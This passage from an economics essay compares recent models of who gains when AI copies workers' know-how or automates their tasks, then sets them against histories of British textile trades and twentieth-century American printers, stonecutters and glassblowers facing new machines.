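The last row shows the case where the AI is more productive than the workers. Total output rises to 24, but workers who bargain individually get none of it, because the firm loses nothing when one of them leaves. If they bargain together, they get half.

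Under individual ownership, revealing more can no longer reduce a worker's own pay, so nobody has a reason to hide anything. But each worker's data strengthens the firm's position against everyone else, so the harm falls on colleagues instead. The formal result covers both periods and requires at least three identical workers, because with only two, the firm's need for a second source of data would also affect pay in the first period. In the abstract for Li's March 2026 presentation of the work, Cullen and colleagues still reported that individual ownership could backfire and collective ownership would not (CIRHR, *Labor as Capital*, 2026).

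How badly individual ownership backfires depends on how well one person's data can replace another's. If an AI produces 3 with one worker's data and 6 with both workers' data, each worker who bargains alone earns 3.50. If the AI is useless without both sets of data, each earns 5 again. If both sets are essential to an AI that produces 12, each worker would earn 7 by bargaining alone, more than the 6 each would get by bargaining together, because either one could destroy the whole gain by leaving. Cullen and colleagues rule out this last kind of case by assuming that workers' data are substitutes. That seems reasonable for a call center with hundreds of people answering similar questions, but less obviously so for a small team of specialists who each know a different part of a process.

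### What the union has to be able to do

The favorable result for collective ownership assumes a union with no internal conflicts and complete control over its members' data. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that high- and low-skilled members may disagree about how to share the money, and that it is legally uncertain who owns data employees create on the firm's equipment. The two-worker example shows that the result depends heavily on these assumptions.

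One member could undermine the union by selling their data separately. With the union intact, the firm pays its two workers a total of 10 and keeps 10. If it secretly bought one worker's data, it could produce 6 from each post without a worker. That would leave only 8 of the 20 to negotiate over, and each worker's pay would fall from 5 to 2. The firm would save 6 in wages and the seller would lose 3, so any payment between 3 and 6 would make both better off at the other worker's expense. The union therefore has to be able to stop members from selling individually, which means taking away the right that survey participants liked best.

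The union's control over its own data would also be worth nothing if a software company sold an AI trained on similar workers at another firm, and that AI also produced 6 in an empty post. The same is true if the firm keeps using a model that it trained before talks broke down. An ordinary union that bargains over wages but can't withdraw the data gets each member 2 instead of 5. Cullen and colleagues expect firms to keep needing their own workers' data, because AI has to learn about particular clients, products and procedures. A union at one workplace can rely less on that need as general-purpose AI gets better at unfamiliar work.

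Skill differences cause a separate problem. Suppose one worker produces 14 and the other 6. Without AI they would earn 7 and 3. If the union wins half of the 20 and splits it equally, the more productive worker gets 5 instead of 7 and might prefer to negotiate alone. The union could pay 7 and 3 instead, but it would have to measure each member's contribution, and the model assumes that contracts cannot specify contributions of know-how.

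The model also assumes that hiding know-how takes effort and sharing it doesn't. That fits recorded phone calls, but not written documentation. If one member's careful notes would raise the firm's output by 10, and the union passes half of every gain to its members in equal shares, the writer gets 2.50 in a union of two and 0.05 in a union of a hundred. A large union prevents members from undercutting one another, but it gives each member little reason to do the extra work of documenting what they know for the AI.

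### Sharing profits without sharing decisions

In the outcomes that Cullen and colleagues compare, AI changes what people earn, but nobody loses a job. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts with a fixed wage and studies how many workers firms replace. Workers in its model are also customers, so each layoff reduces other firms' sales.

In an example with ten identical firms, each firm pays a wage of 1 per task. AI does a task for 0.3, so automating it saves 0.7. The displaced worker recovers 30 percent of the lost wage from a new job or other sources and would have spent half of the unrecovered 0.7 on these firms' products. Each automated task therefore costs the ten firms 0.35 in sales. They share the loss equally, so the firm that automates loses only 0.035.

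Tasks also become harder to hand to AI as a firm automates more of them. With friction set at 1, the extra cost of automating the next task equals the share of tasks already automated. Each firm keeps going until that cost uses up its gain:

share automated = 0.7 − 0.035 = 0.665

If the ten firms chose together to maximize their combined profit, they would count the whole loss of sales:

share automated = 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35

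The difference, 0.315, is excess automation, which lowers both profits and workers' incomes. A single firm can't fix this by automating less, because it would give up its own cost savings and still lose sales because of the other firms' layoffs. A monopolist would not automate too much, because it would bear the full loss of sales. The excess grows with the number of competitors.

If every firm has to pay all of its profit to workers, a layoff reduces sales more than once, because lower sales mean lower profits, smaller payments to workers and still lower sales. In the formula, the loss of 0.35 is then divided by 5.5 rather than by 10, the number of firms. Each firm perceives a loss of 0.064 and automates 0.636 of its tasks. Excess automation falls only from 0.315 to 0.286.

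Firms wouldn't share profits voluntarily either, because they would get back only 5% of what they gave. Workers would spend half of the money, and a tenth of that spending would return to the firm that shared it.

The workers in this example have a right to all of the firm's profit but no control over its decisions. Management still chooses the amount of automation that maximizes profit, and it doesn't count workers' lost wages as a cost. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention codetermination, which gives employees seats on company boards, as one way to share profits. Board seats also give employees some influence over decisions, but the model doesn't include that influence.

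Their numbers imply that if workers ran one of the firms and wanted to maximize the total of its profit and members' earnings, it would automate nothing. Replacing a member with AI would save the firm 0.7, but the member would lose 0.7 in income. These amounts cancel out, and friction and lost sales would then make automation a net loss. AI costs 0.3, the same amount a displaced member would still receive, so it would have to become somewhat cheaper before the members wanted any of it.

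Severance pay also works better than profit sharing in this example, because it applies to each automated task. If workers could bargain for severance of 0.2 per displaced worker, the share of automated tasks would fall from 66.5 to 47.5 percent. Some excess automation would remain, since a firm's workers have no reason to bargain on behalf of competitors that lose sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas raise the same objection to proposals to give workers AI agents that bargain for them and rights over training data. They propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that automating it imposes on other firms. In the example, the tax is 0.315, which reduces automation to the cooperative level of 35 percent.

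The size of the problem depends heavily on how much of their income workers spend in their own sector. A share of half is plausible only if the sector includes much of what people buy. If the share is 5 percent, excess automation falls to about 0.03. The excess disappears if displaced workers find jobs that pay as well as their old ones. If the new jobs pay better, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think either outcome is unlikely in the near future, because displaced workers have usually had large, lasting losses of earnings.

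### Local ownership and the automation trap

Banerjee and Wang's *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) studies local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that can use the same AI for augmentation or automation. A firm can keep a full team of specialists who work with the AI, or use the AI to do much of the team's work. Teams provide better service and earn more from each dollar of sales, but the firm has to pay their salaries even when business is slow. An automated firm pays for AI only as it completes jobs, and the fees go to a developer outside the region.

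An example with invented numbers shows how this can trap the region. A firm pays 100 in wages if it keeps a full team and 20 if it automates. After AI fees, it keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales with a full team and 60 cents if it automates. The owners live elsewhere. Each firm sells 230 to outside customers, and local workers spend half their wages on local services, so sales per firm are 280 if every firm keeps its team and 240 if every firm automates. The table gives one firm's profit.

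| | The other firms keep their teams | The other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its team | 152 | 116 |
| This firm automates | 148 | 124 |

This firm keeps its teams if the others keep theirs and automates if they automate, although every firm would earn 152 rather than 124 if they all had teams. The tipping point comes when two-thirds of the firms have teams. In the full model, firms can reorganize only from time to time, so their choices also depend on what they expect to happen. From the same starting point, they may rebuild their teams if they expect local business to grow, or automate if they expect it to shrink.

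Local ownership does not solve the problem, because the AI fees still go to the developer even though the wages saved by automation stay in the region as dividends. An automated firm pays the developer 40 cents of each sales dollar, compared with 10 cents for a firm with a team, whoever owns the shares. With outside owners, the example has two stable outcomes when automation replaces between 73 and 84 percent of a team. If residents own all the shares and sales with full teams are still 280, the range widens to between 66 and 84 percent.

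That comparison holds local sales with full teams constant, but a real buyout would change them. If residents bought the firms and outside customers kept spending 230, dividends would raise local spending, and sales with full teams would reach 418. The trap would then appear only if automation replaced about 99 percent of a team. Banerjee and Wang recognize that local ownership can prevent the trap in this way. Their result is best read as a warning that local ownership does not guarantee an escape, rather than as evidence that it makes matters worse.

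The residents, like the workers in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, receive income without changing how firms decide. Worker control would help only if the displaced workers had earned more at the firm than they could elsewhere. In the automated region, if one firm rebuilt its team while the others stayed automated, the combined income of its owners and workers would rise by 72, from 144 to 216. The firm would pay its returning workers 80 in wages, so its profit would fall by 8. A firm run by its workers would rebuild the team anyway if the returning workers could earn less than 72 elsewhere, but would stay automated if they could earn more.

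To escape the trap, Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay firms that keep their teams. California and China already have a similar system for cars, where manufacturers that sell too few electric vehicles buy credits from those that sell more. The payments would need no public money and would end once every firm had rebuilt its team.

### Where the models agree and clash

In all four models, a problem arises when people or firms act separately, but the models differ in who or what coordinates them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's condition favors coordination by headquarters, while Cullen and colleagues propose a union of workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas rely on a tax authority, and Banerjee and Wang rely on payments within an industry.

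The sharpest disagreement is over who should own know-how once AI can copy it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's reasoning suggests headquarters should, while that of Cullen and colleagues suggests workers should own it collectively. The answer depends largely on whether workers can withhold what they know. If they can't, central ownership improves coordination without any loss. If they can do so easily, the records headquarters owns may contain little of value. The two proposals could also be combined, with headquarters coordinating the work and licensing the data from a workers' organization.

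Collective data ownership and an automation tax address different harms, so an argument for one is not an argument against the other. Even if a union raises its members' pay from 2 to 5, their employer can still lose customers because other firms have laid people off. The tax would reduce those layoffs, but it wouldn't stop an employer from using workers' own data to push down their pay.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas disagree with Banerjee and Wang about whether firms would keep their workers once all of them had agreed to. The answer can change as AI improves. If automated firms in the regional example kept 70 cents of each sales dollar instead of 60, any firm could raise its profit from 152 to 176 by automating while the others kept their teams. All of them would then automate, and each would earn only 148. Temporary payments would no longer be enough to preserve the teams, and the region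 would need a permanent tax or subsidy, as in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model.

The four models can show how ownership affects pay, and two can also show how it affects the number of tasks firms automate. They can't show whether worker ownership would change which tools get invented, because none includes a developer who chooses between building tools that assist workers and tools that replace them.

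## British textile workers and their machines

British textile workers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had very different rights over their machines. Framework knitters, who made stockings, mostly rented theirs, while many handloom weavers owned their looms. Mule spinners worked on machines that belonged to the mill owner, but they directed the work themselves. The weavers' pay fell most steeply even though they owned the most. The spinners kept the most control over their work without owning any of their machines.

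### Renting a stocking frame

A stocking frame was a hand-powered knitting machine with about 3,500 metal parts, according to Higgens in *The Framework Knitters of Derbyshire*. A merchant called a hosier supplied yarn and paid for the stockings by the dozen. A man usually worked the frame at home while his wife sewed the seams and his children wound the yarn. Few families could afford a frame, so hosiers bought frames and deducted weekly rent from the knitters' pay.

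Owning a frame was worth little to a knitter without access to yarn and buyers. Hosiers gave work first to the frames they rented out, so knitters who owned their frames often went short of work. Many sold their frames and rented a hosier's, and some paid rent while still working their own, according to Barrow upon Soar Heritage's *The Organisation of the Industry*.

The rents were high compared with the price of a frame. In 1844 a second-hand narrow frame cost £4 to £8 and rented for 1 shilling a week (a pound was 20 shillings), so the rent covered its price in 80 to 160 weeks. A wide frame cost £10 to £12 and could rent for 3 shillings a week, enough to cover its price in 80 weeks or less. Most frames lasted at least twenty years. Owners were supposed to pay for repairs, and the largest owners put their return at about 7.5 percent a year. The government commissioner who investigated the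 trade thought that figure very low. Victoria County History's *The City of Leicester* (1958) mentions one investor who made £500 in a year from 60 glove frames that had cost £500.

Knitters also paid for winding, seaming and a place in the workshop. In Leicester in 1845, rent averaged 1 shilling 10 pence a week among the witnesses who stated it, and the other charges averaged 3 shillings 10 pence. Two years later, 500 Leicester knitters earned £194 between them in one week and lost £77 of it to deductions. The average knitter took home 4 shillings 8 pence out of 7 shillings 9 pence.

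Many knitters owed the full rent on their frames even when they were ill or had no yarn, which gave owners a reason to keep too many frames in use. Suppose a middleman has enough yarn to keep ten knitters busy, and each earns 12 shillings and pays 2 in rent. The middleman collects 20 shillings, and each knitter keeps 10. If the middleman divides the same yarn among twenty knitters, each earns 6 shillings, still pays 2 and keeps 4. The middleman now collects 40 shillings, although the knitters make no more stockings.

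People in the trade called this "spreading the work". Leicester manufacturers mostly denied charging full rent when work was scarce, but the Victoria County History says the case against the middlemen is clear. The practice kept underemployed knitters in an overcrowded trade, and the rents attracted investors from outside it, including bakers and brewers.

### What the Luddites attacked

The Luddites, who began breaking frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811, objected to what hosiers used some of the frames to make. Higgens attributes the attacks to fear of powered machinery, but the frames were hand-powered, and the first known attempt to drive a hosiery machine by steam came in 1829.

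A wide frame could produce a broad piece of fabric, which workers then cut up and sewed into stockings. These "cut-ups" took less time and skill than stockings shaped on the frame, so hosiers paid less for them. In March 1811 knitters tried to negotiate higher wages and an end to cut-ups. When the talks failed, they smashed 63 frames in the village of Arnold and another 200 across the county within three weeks, according to Knitting Together, a website on the industry's history. By 1817 they had destroyed about a thousand.

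The knitters demanded a control right, a say in what the frames produced, but didn't get it. The government sent 12,000 troops and made frame-breaking punishable by death. Knitters in the 1840s still blamed cut-ups for their low pay.

### Whether frame rent delayed steam power

By 1845 most other British textile industries had moved into factories, but knitters still used frames that differed only in detail from the one William Lee invented in 1589. Owners collected rent on hand frames in good weeks and bad, and the knitters, who worked at home, paid for light and heating. An owner who built a factory would have to cover those costs and would earn nothing from idle machines. A large powered frame also cost £200 or more and would have saved little on labor because knitters' wages were so low. Outside owners therefore had reasons to automate slowly, whereas in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model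 they automate too soon because they want to avoid paying high wages.

Rent income is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a newcomer with no hand frames had no rents to lose. Powered frames also couldn't narrow a stocking automatically to fit the leg until William Cotton's machine of 1864. The Victoria County History says the knitters' dislike of factory hours was probably the greatest obstacle. Knitting Together gives more weight to prejudice among both hosiers and knitters, who regarded the new knitting methods as inferior and left foreign firms to develop them.

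Ending the rent took thirty years. In 1844 a court in Leicester ruled that the rent broke the Truck Act of 1831, a law against paying workers in goods, but a higher court reversed the decision. In 1853 Parliament rejected a bill to abolish the rent, and the following year it ignored a committee's criticism of the practice. It made the deductions illegal in the Hosiery Manufacture (Wages) Act of 1874, which the Victoria County History dates to 1875. Some employers had already replaced rent with fines or a percentage of wages. As late as 1892, some knitters were still leaving money behind for their employer on payday.

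Factories then spread quickly, and by 1890 powered machines made about 95 percent of the industry's output. The Victoria County History calls the abolition of frame rent perhaps the most important reason for the faster change. However, new laws in the same period also brought factory inspectors into small workshops and required the children who wound the yarn to attend school. Both made hand knitting more expensive, so the timing alone doesn't establish how much of the change was due to the end of frame rent.

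### Handloom weavers and the power loom

Handloom weavers were much more independent. Looms were cheap and the work was easy to learn, so many families owned a loom and paid for its upkeep. Others rented looms from merchants but could take their work elsewhere. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) note in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that people even spoke of weavers as selling their cloth rather than their labor.

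Automation helped the weavers at first. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. The cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, who reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week in the trade's best years, between 1780 and 1800. Factory owners then began to install power looms.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Weekly earnings | Power looms |
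|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 20 shillings | Very few |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 8 shillings 3 pence | 14,150 |
| Early 1830s | 200,000 to 250,000 | 6 shillings 3 pence (1830) | At least 100,000 (1833) |

Cotton factory workers earned about half as much as weavers in 1806. Factory pay barely changed, but weavers' pay fell so far that by 1820 they earned a fifth less than factory workers. According to evidence given to a parliamentary committee in 1835, a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Weavers were petitioning for help and may have exaggerated, but Acemoglu and Johnson point out that unsympathetic observers also described their poverty.

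Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse in weavers' pay to automation, but their figures are also consistent with a second cause, overcrowding in the trade. Weavers had lost more than half their pay by 1820, when there was still only one power loom for every 17 weavers. In the first decade of the century a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom, though by the mid-1820s it could produce up to seven and a half times as much. The number of weavers grew by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820. Anyone with a little money could buy a loom and compete for the same work, which probably lowered pay before the power loom made recovery impossible.

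The weavers had few other jobs to move to. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and machines had already taken over much of spinning. Some weavers also refused to give up their independence for better-paid factory work, which meant becoming what people called a "hand". At home, they could choose their own hours and work alongside their families.

The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book admitting he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' poverty probably influenced him, since he sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief at the time, though nobody has identified exactly when his view changed. They combine his later view with the work of the historian E. P. Thompson, who emphasized in the 1960s that factory workers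 had lost control over their daily lives.

They draw on Ricardo to argue that higher output per worker doesn't guarantee higher wages. Automation raises wages only if it also leads to new tasks or to enough hiring elsewhere. They draw on Thompson to argue that workers need enough power to claim a share of the gains. The weavers had neither advantage. Few new tasks appeared before the railways, workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, and fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832.

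Weavers who owned their looms kept all the income from them and had complete control over when to run them. But they had no rights over the power looms in other people's factories, and the cloth from those factories helped set the price of the weavers' cloth.

### Mule spinners and the self-acting mule

A spinning mule had a moving carriage that drew out and twisted hundreds of threads at a time. Each spinner in a mill hired, trained, supervised and paid a few younger assistants, called piecers, who mended broken threads. In 1825 the engineer Richard Roberts introduced a "self-acting" mule that performed some of the spinner's movements automatically. Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for factories, said it would let mills replace skilled men with cheaper women and children. Karl Marx relied on Ure and wrote that mills had done this by the 1840s.

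Both were wrong, as the economist Lazonick (2016) explains in *Innovative Enterprise or Sweatshop Economics?*. Men, now called minders, remained the main workers on self-acting mules well into the twentieth century. By the late 1800s they had one of the strongest craft unions in Britain. Lazonick gives two main reasons. Despite its name, the machine still required an experienced person's constant attention. The minders also managed the piecers, so a mill without minders would have needed another way to recruit, train and supervise its workers.

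Huberman (1995), in *When Piece Rates Work*, puts more weight on the spinners' ability to hold back output. Bolton mills specialized in fine yarn and used very long mules that took considerable strength to operate. Employers struggled to replace the men who ran them, so the men could work slowly with little fear of dismissal. Oldham mills made coarser yarn on smaller machines and initially hired a larger proportion of women and young people for the self-acting mules. Most minders there were still men, but employers could credibly threaten to replace them. Ure's prediction was therefore more plausible in Oldham than in Bolton.

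Men had taken over the larger mules before spinning moved into factories. *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning* uses 845 wage records from one firm's home-based spinners between 1788 and 1792. It finds that men and women often received the same rate for the same work, but men earned more because they ran the larger mules, which took more strength and made yarn that paid better. This helps explain how men got the job, but not why they kept it once a machine did more of the heavy work.

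Written price lists helped spinners keep the gains from working harder. A spinner who makes 300 pounds of yarn a week at a penny a pound earns 25 shillings. If the spinner works harder and makes 330 pounds, pay rises to 27 shillings 6 pence. If the mill then cuts the rate so that pay returns to 25 shillings, the spinner has gained nothing and will hold back next time. A list that fixes the rate for every mill in the district removes the threat of such a cut.

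Huberman found a Bolton list from 1813, decades earlier than the lists historians had documented. After a bitter strike in 1822 and 1823, employers won lower rates per pound on larger mules but kept the list, partly because replacing the strikers had been so hard. Oldham adopted its list in 1872, after a strike at about 200 mills.

The spinners' pay didn't keep up with productivity until such lists became common. Between 1830 and 1850, output per worker rose about 2 percent a year while earnings stagnated. Between 1870 and 1913, real earnings rose about 1.5 percent a year, slightly faster than productivity.

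The lists also affected investment. Under Bolton's list, spinners kept the whole gain from a faster machine, and the labor cost of a pound of yarn fell by only 2 percent between 1876 and 1907. Oldham's later lists divided the gain between mill and spinner, and the labor cost there fell by 15 percent. Bolton's mills still bought new mules, but fine spinning grew more slowly than coarse spinning. Huberman also argues that the lists made it harder for the industry to switch to ring spinning, a rival technology that required organizing work differently. If so, workers who owned no machines still influenced which ones their employers bought.

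Much of the minders' control was over other workers. Minders were employees too, and a piecer might one day become a minder, but until then the minder was the piecer's boss. Minders decided how hard the piecers worked and what most of them earned, and could keep most of the reward when the whole team sped up. The revised Oldham list of 1876 barred piecers from sharing in some of the payments for extra work.

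### Marglin and Landes on the origins of factories

The economist Stephen Marglin argued in *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974) that factories arose because they gave owners control over workers. In his account, merchants first divided home production into small tasks so that no worker could make and sell a whole product without them. They then moved workers into factories to control their hours and effort. He argued that both changes could benefit owners without producing more from the same labor and materials, because they let owners keep more of the result.

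An invented example shows how this could work. A spinner at home makes 50 pounds of yarn in a 50-hour week. In a factory, the same spinner works 72 hours for the same weekly pay and makes 66 pounds. Output per hour falls by 8 percent, but the owner's labor cost per pound falls by 24 percent. The owner saves money because the spinner works 22 more hours for no extra pay.

The historian David Landes replied that factories won because their machines made goods more cheaply. He agreed that owners wanted more control over their workers, but noted that home production was cheap too, since merchants didn't have to pay for buildings or supervisors. He thought only powered machinery was productive enough to overcome that advantage. Marglin had already answered part of this by pointing out that people used the same spinning jennies and handlooms in cottages and factories.

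In *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, the historian Berg (1988) thinks Marglin concentrates on the factory building and neglects the machine, which gave owners a further means of control. She argues that Landes treats technology as though it had a direction of its own. Crowds destroyed spinning jennies in 1767 and 1769 and attacked ten factories in 1779, although Landes claimed that early textile machines met almost no resistance. France had fewer than 900 jennies on the eve of its revolution, compared with about 20,000 in England, which is hard to explain if the machine's advantages were irresistible.

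Her best evidence for Marglin's side concerns Richard Arkwright's water frame, a spinning machine that he patented in 1769. The original was small and had a handle, and a replica in London's Science Museum spins well. Families could have used it at home, but they could also have copied it there without paying Arkwright. His partnership licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, which made economic sense only in a water-powered mill. By the time Arkwright lost the patent in 1785, people no longer thought of the water frame as a small machine. The claim that the partners meant to prevent unpaid copying is a historian's inference, and no document records their motive.

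The three trades support different parts of the argument. Power looms spread fastest once they were much more productive than handlooms, as Landes would expect. Stocking-frame owners stayed out of factories for decades, although factories would have given them more control, perhaps because rent already brought them a good income. Mule spinning also counts against the simplest version of Marglin's claim, since mill owners owned both the factory and the machines but still left much of the management to the minders.

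### Ownership as a cause

Looms were cheap, which could explain both why so many weavers owned one and why so many people crowded into the trade. The weavers' case therefore does not show that owning looms harmed them. A long mule, by contrast, was too expensive for a spinner to buy, and few people could run one. As Pagano and Rowthorn's theory holds, technology also influences who can own it.

Berg gives similar weight to the supply of workers. Merchants in many parts of England used the same basic system of supplying materials to home workers, but the workers' bargaining power varied widely. In the overcrowded East Midlands, framework knitters were badly exploited. In early Lancashire cotton, where workers were scarcer, they had some control over merchants and markets.

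None of the three trades shows what happens when workers own the new machine, because the weavers who owned handlooms did not own the power looms that competed with them. Some other textile workers came closer. Clothiers in the West Riding of Yorkshire, who were small independent producers, ran mills cooperatively, and ribbon weavers in Coventry used steam power in "cottage factories" attached to their homes. Berg cites such cases as evidence that large factories weren't the only possible path. She also reports that Europe's craft-based industries eventually lost out in international competition, but it is unclear whether their form of ownership was responsible.

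Comparisons within one trade are more informative. Bolton and Oldham spun cotton on similar mules under different price lists, and the lists affected how the gains were shared and probably how much mills invested. But the towns also made different yarn and had different labor markets, and the lists gave spinners no part in designing the mules. The clearest evidence on which tools get invented is Arkwright's patent, which let the inventor, rather than the mill owners or the spinners, keep a home version of his machine off the market.

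## Printers, dockers and machinists in the twentieth century

American printers, dockers and machinists, like the mule spinners, worked with machines their employers owned. The printers' union controlled who ran one new machine and later held a veto over others. Dockers on the West Coast could obstruct labor-saving methods and agreed to sell that power. Machinists usually had no formal say over which machines their employers bought, although employers still depended on the machinists' knowledge.

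### The Linotype

In the late 1880s compositors still set type much as they had in the sixteenth century, picking metal letters from a case one at a time. A Linotype operator typed on a keyboard instead, and the machine lined up a mold for each letter and then cast the whole line in hot metal. Barnett (1926), in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, estimates that an operator could set at least 4,000 ems an hour (an em is a printer's measure of type), compared with about 1,000 by hand.

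Printing offices in the United States and Canada had about 7,500 Linotypes by January 1904. Barnett counts each machine as doing the work of four compositors, adds half because many machines ran more than one shift, and subtracts a fifth because operators worked shorter days. By this estimate, the machines did the work of 7,500 × 4 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 36,000 compositors.

The International Typographical Union decided early not to oppose the Linotype. In 1888, when fewer than 100 of the machines were running, it told its local branches to recognize them and seek pay equal to that for hand work. A year later it required that only trained printers operate them. It kept apprentices off the machines until the last weeks of their training, so that displaced compositors would get the jobs. Local branches accepted lower pay while members learned, and some bought or rented machines for practice. The union's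 president also warned members against competing with the Linotype by working for less, because that would have meant pay cuts of at least 40 percent.

Far fewer than 36,000 people lost their jobs. In 15 New York offices that installed 293 machines, the number of regular printers fell from 1,512 to 968, or by less than two per machine. That count excludes another 396 people who had worked there as substitutes. Cheaper typesetting then led newspapers to print more pages, and after 1897 the extra work more than offset the labor the machines saved. Older compositors suffered most, because many couldn't type fast enough and had specialized in the work the Linotype took over.

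The operators gained mainly shorter hours. In New York in 1891, a compositor who set 1,000 ems an hour at the union rate of 40 cents per 1,000 ems earned $4 in a ten-hour day. In 1904 a Linotype operator on the day shift earned the same $4 in eight hours. At 4,000 ems an hour, the labor cost of setting 1,000 ems fell from 40 cents to 12.5. Customers received much of the saving, and in 1896 a trade journal complained that printing firms "foolishly give to the public advantages which should accrue to them."

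### How much the printers' rule mattered

Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor, credited the union's strength with sparing the printers a disaster. One of the federation's organizers said typists would have been running the machines if the union hadn't stepped in.

Barnett thinks the union mostly required what employers would have done anyway. Non-union offices and offices in other countries also hired printers to run Linotypes. Employers in several cities tried unskilled operators and gave up. An operator needed to know almost everything a compositor knew except where the letters were in the case. A Linotype cost nearly as much to keep when it ran slowly as when it ran fast, so employers had good reason to pay for a skilled operator.

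Barnett's figures on women are less convincing. Women made up about 15 percent of printers and compositors but only 5 percent of machine operators, which he takes as a sign that employers were not replacing skilled workers with cheaper ones. But the labor economist John Commons believed the union had kept women out, which would also fit the figures. The behavior of non-union offices is better evidence, because the union's rules did not bind them.

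The printers' control did not change the machine and probably sped up its adoption, since the union supplied employers with trained operators. It also had little effect on the pace of work. In 1893 the union forbade members to accept jobs with a required output, but nearly all newspapers set one anyway, and the union dropped the rule ten years later. Even the shorter day suited newspaper publishers, who wanted to set more type in the last hours before printing.

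### Stonecutters and bottle blowers

Barnett compares the printers with stonecutters and bottle makers, who fared much worse. The stone planer cut the flat surfaces and moldings that stonecutters had made with hammer and chisel. The Owens machine drew molten glass from a tank and formed bottles automatically, so its attendants needed little skill.

| Machine | Handworkers that one operator could match | Union's main policy | Skilled jobs | Pay of those who stayed |
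|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype | 4 | Run the machine | Grew after 1897 | Hourly pay up about 20 percent |
| Stone planer | 8 | Restrict or ban the machine | About half gone by 1915 | Rose slightly less than in similar trades |
| Owens and later automatic bottle machines | 18 (Owens) | Cut pay for hand work | Nearly 10,000 in 1907, about 1,500 in 1924 | Fell far behind other trades |

The stonecutters tried hardest to stop their machine, the stone planer. In 1896 the Chicago union limited planers to eight hours a day, and contractors responded by installing more of them. In 1899 the union shut down every planer in the city, leaving machinery worth more than $100,000 idle until after a building strike the next year. Contractors then hired members of a rival union that accepted machinery without limits. The national union also tried to keep planed stone out of cities that had no planers, but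 its own branches near the quarries wanted the work and kept shipping the stone. The national union gave up its rules on planers in 1908, but the St. Louis branch held out until 1915 with help from other building unions. Union control over a whole local industry could therefore delay the machine by many years.

Two unions responded differently to an earlier bottle machine that still needed skilled operators. In the 1890s the Flint Glass Workers insisted that employers pay as much in wages for each jar made by machine as for one made by hand. The patent's owner stopped making such jars in his own union factory and licensed the machine to non-union firms. The Glass Bottle Blowers accepted the machine in 1898 and asked employers to hire their members to run it. Blowers who moved to the machines at first earned perhaps half their old pay, but by 1905 operators earned as much as hand blowers.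 Few people had to leave the trade, mainly because demand for bottles was growing quickly.

The same union could do little about the Owens machine. In 1906 its makers said the labor for a gross of pint beer bottles cost 10 cents with the machine and $1.47 by hand. A blower earned three to four times as much as an unskilled laborer, so even at a laborer's wage the hand work would have cost roughly 37 to 49 cents. The 10 cents didn't include the price of the machine, but the gap was so wide that blowers who owned their own factory would probably have bought one too.

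Barnett doubts that the unions' policies explain much of the difference in job losses. The amount of labor a machine saved, its need for skill and the growth in demand mattered more, and all three favored the printers. Unions did better at protecting the wages of members who kept their jobs. Three trades are too few to separate the effects of policy from those of circumstance, especially because unions partly chose their policies to suit the machine. Printers could welcome their machine more easily than glassblowers could, because only the printers' machine still needed workers from the trade.

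### Computers in the composing room

By the early 1960s, a computer could set the line breaks and hyphenation in a newspaper column, which Linotype operators had done by judgment. A typist punched the text onto paper tape, the computer produced a new tape with the line endings added, and that tape ran the typesetting machine. Photocomposition later replaced hot metal with letters on film. The printers' position had depended on employers needing their skill, but a typist could now do much of the work.

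New York's printers still had the power to close newspapers. Their 1962–63 strike, led by the local union's president, Bertram Powers, shut seven papers for 114 days and helped put four of them out of business, according to *The Long Goodbye* (Sherman, 2012). In the mid-1960s the printers also held a veto over new automation equipment. Time's *Another Blackout in New York* reports that the journalists' union demanded a similar veto because it feared printers would get all the jobs connected with the new machines.

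When the New York Post wanted a typesetting computer, Powers demanded half of the savings in wages. The owner, Dorothy Schiff, refused to pay anything while the paper's finances were weak and gave up the computer, as Time's *Newsmen v. Printers* reports. Such a demand can block a machine that would have benefited both sides. If a computer saves 100 in wages and costs 60, the net gain is 40, but an employer who owes the union half of the 100 loses 10 by installing it. If the union claimed half of the net gain instead, the employer would keep 20.

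The veto lost much of its force once newspapers could publish without printers. Powers' members struck the Daily News in May 1974 and found that it could print two million papers a day without them, according to History of Information. A printer interviewed by History Matters recalls that members of other unions crossed the picket line and that some did the printers' work. Powers was arrested at the paper after he crumpled the first printing plate made with its automated equipment. *Powers Play*, in Time, compares this to Luddite machine-breaking.

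In July 1974 the union agreed to let the newspapers automate typesetting as they liked in exchange for job security. The publishers effectively guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the New York Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The contract ran for eleven years, but the printer in the History Matters interview says the guarantee lasted as long as a member wanted to work. The union also kept some say over which tasks belonged to printers. Members approved the deal by 1,009 votes to 41, as Time's *New York Goes Modern* reports. The Times set its last issue by Linotype in July 1978.

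Publishers may have agreed partly because the guarantee would become cheaper each year as printers retired, while the savings from automation would continue. Newspapers could also later pay guaranteed workers to leave. After a strike in Detroit that ended in 1997, a new contract offered about 90 of them $70,000 each to retire early, according to CWA, which by then represented the printers. Because the guarantees covered individual workers rather than positions, people who might have become printers later had no claim. The journalist John Fleischman reported that the head of the publishers' association told its members that workers no longer had "the protective cloak of crafts and skills."

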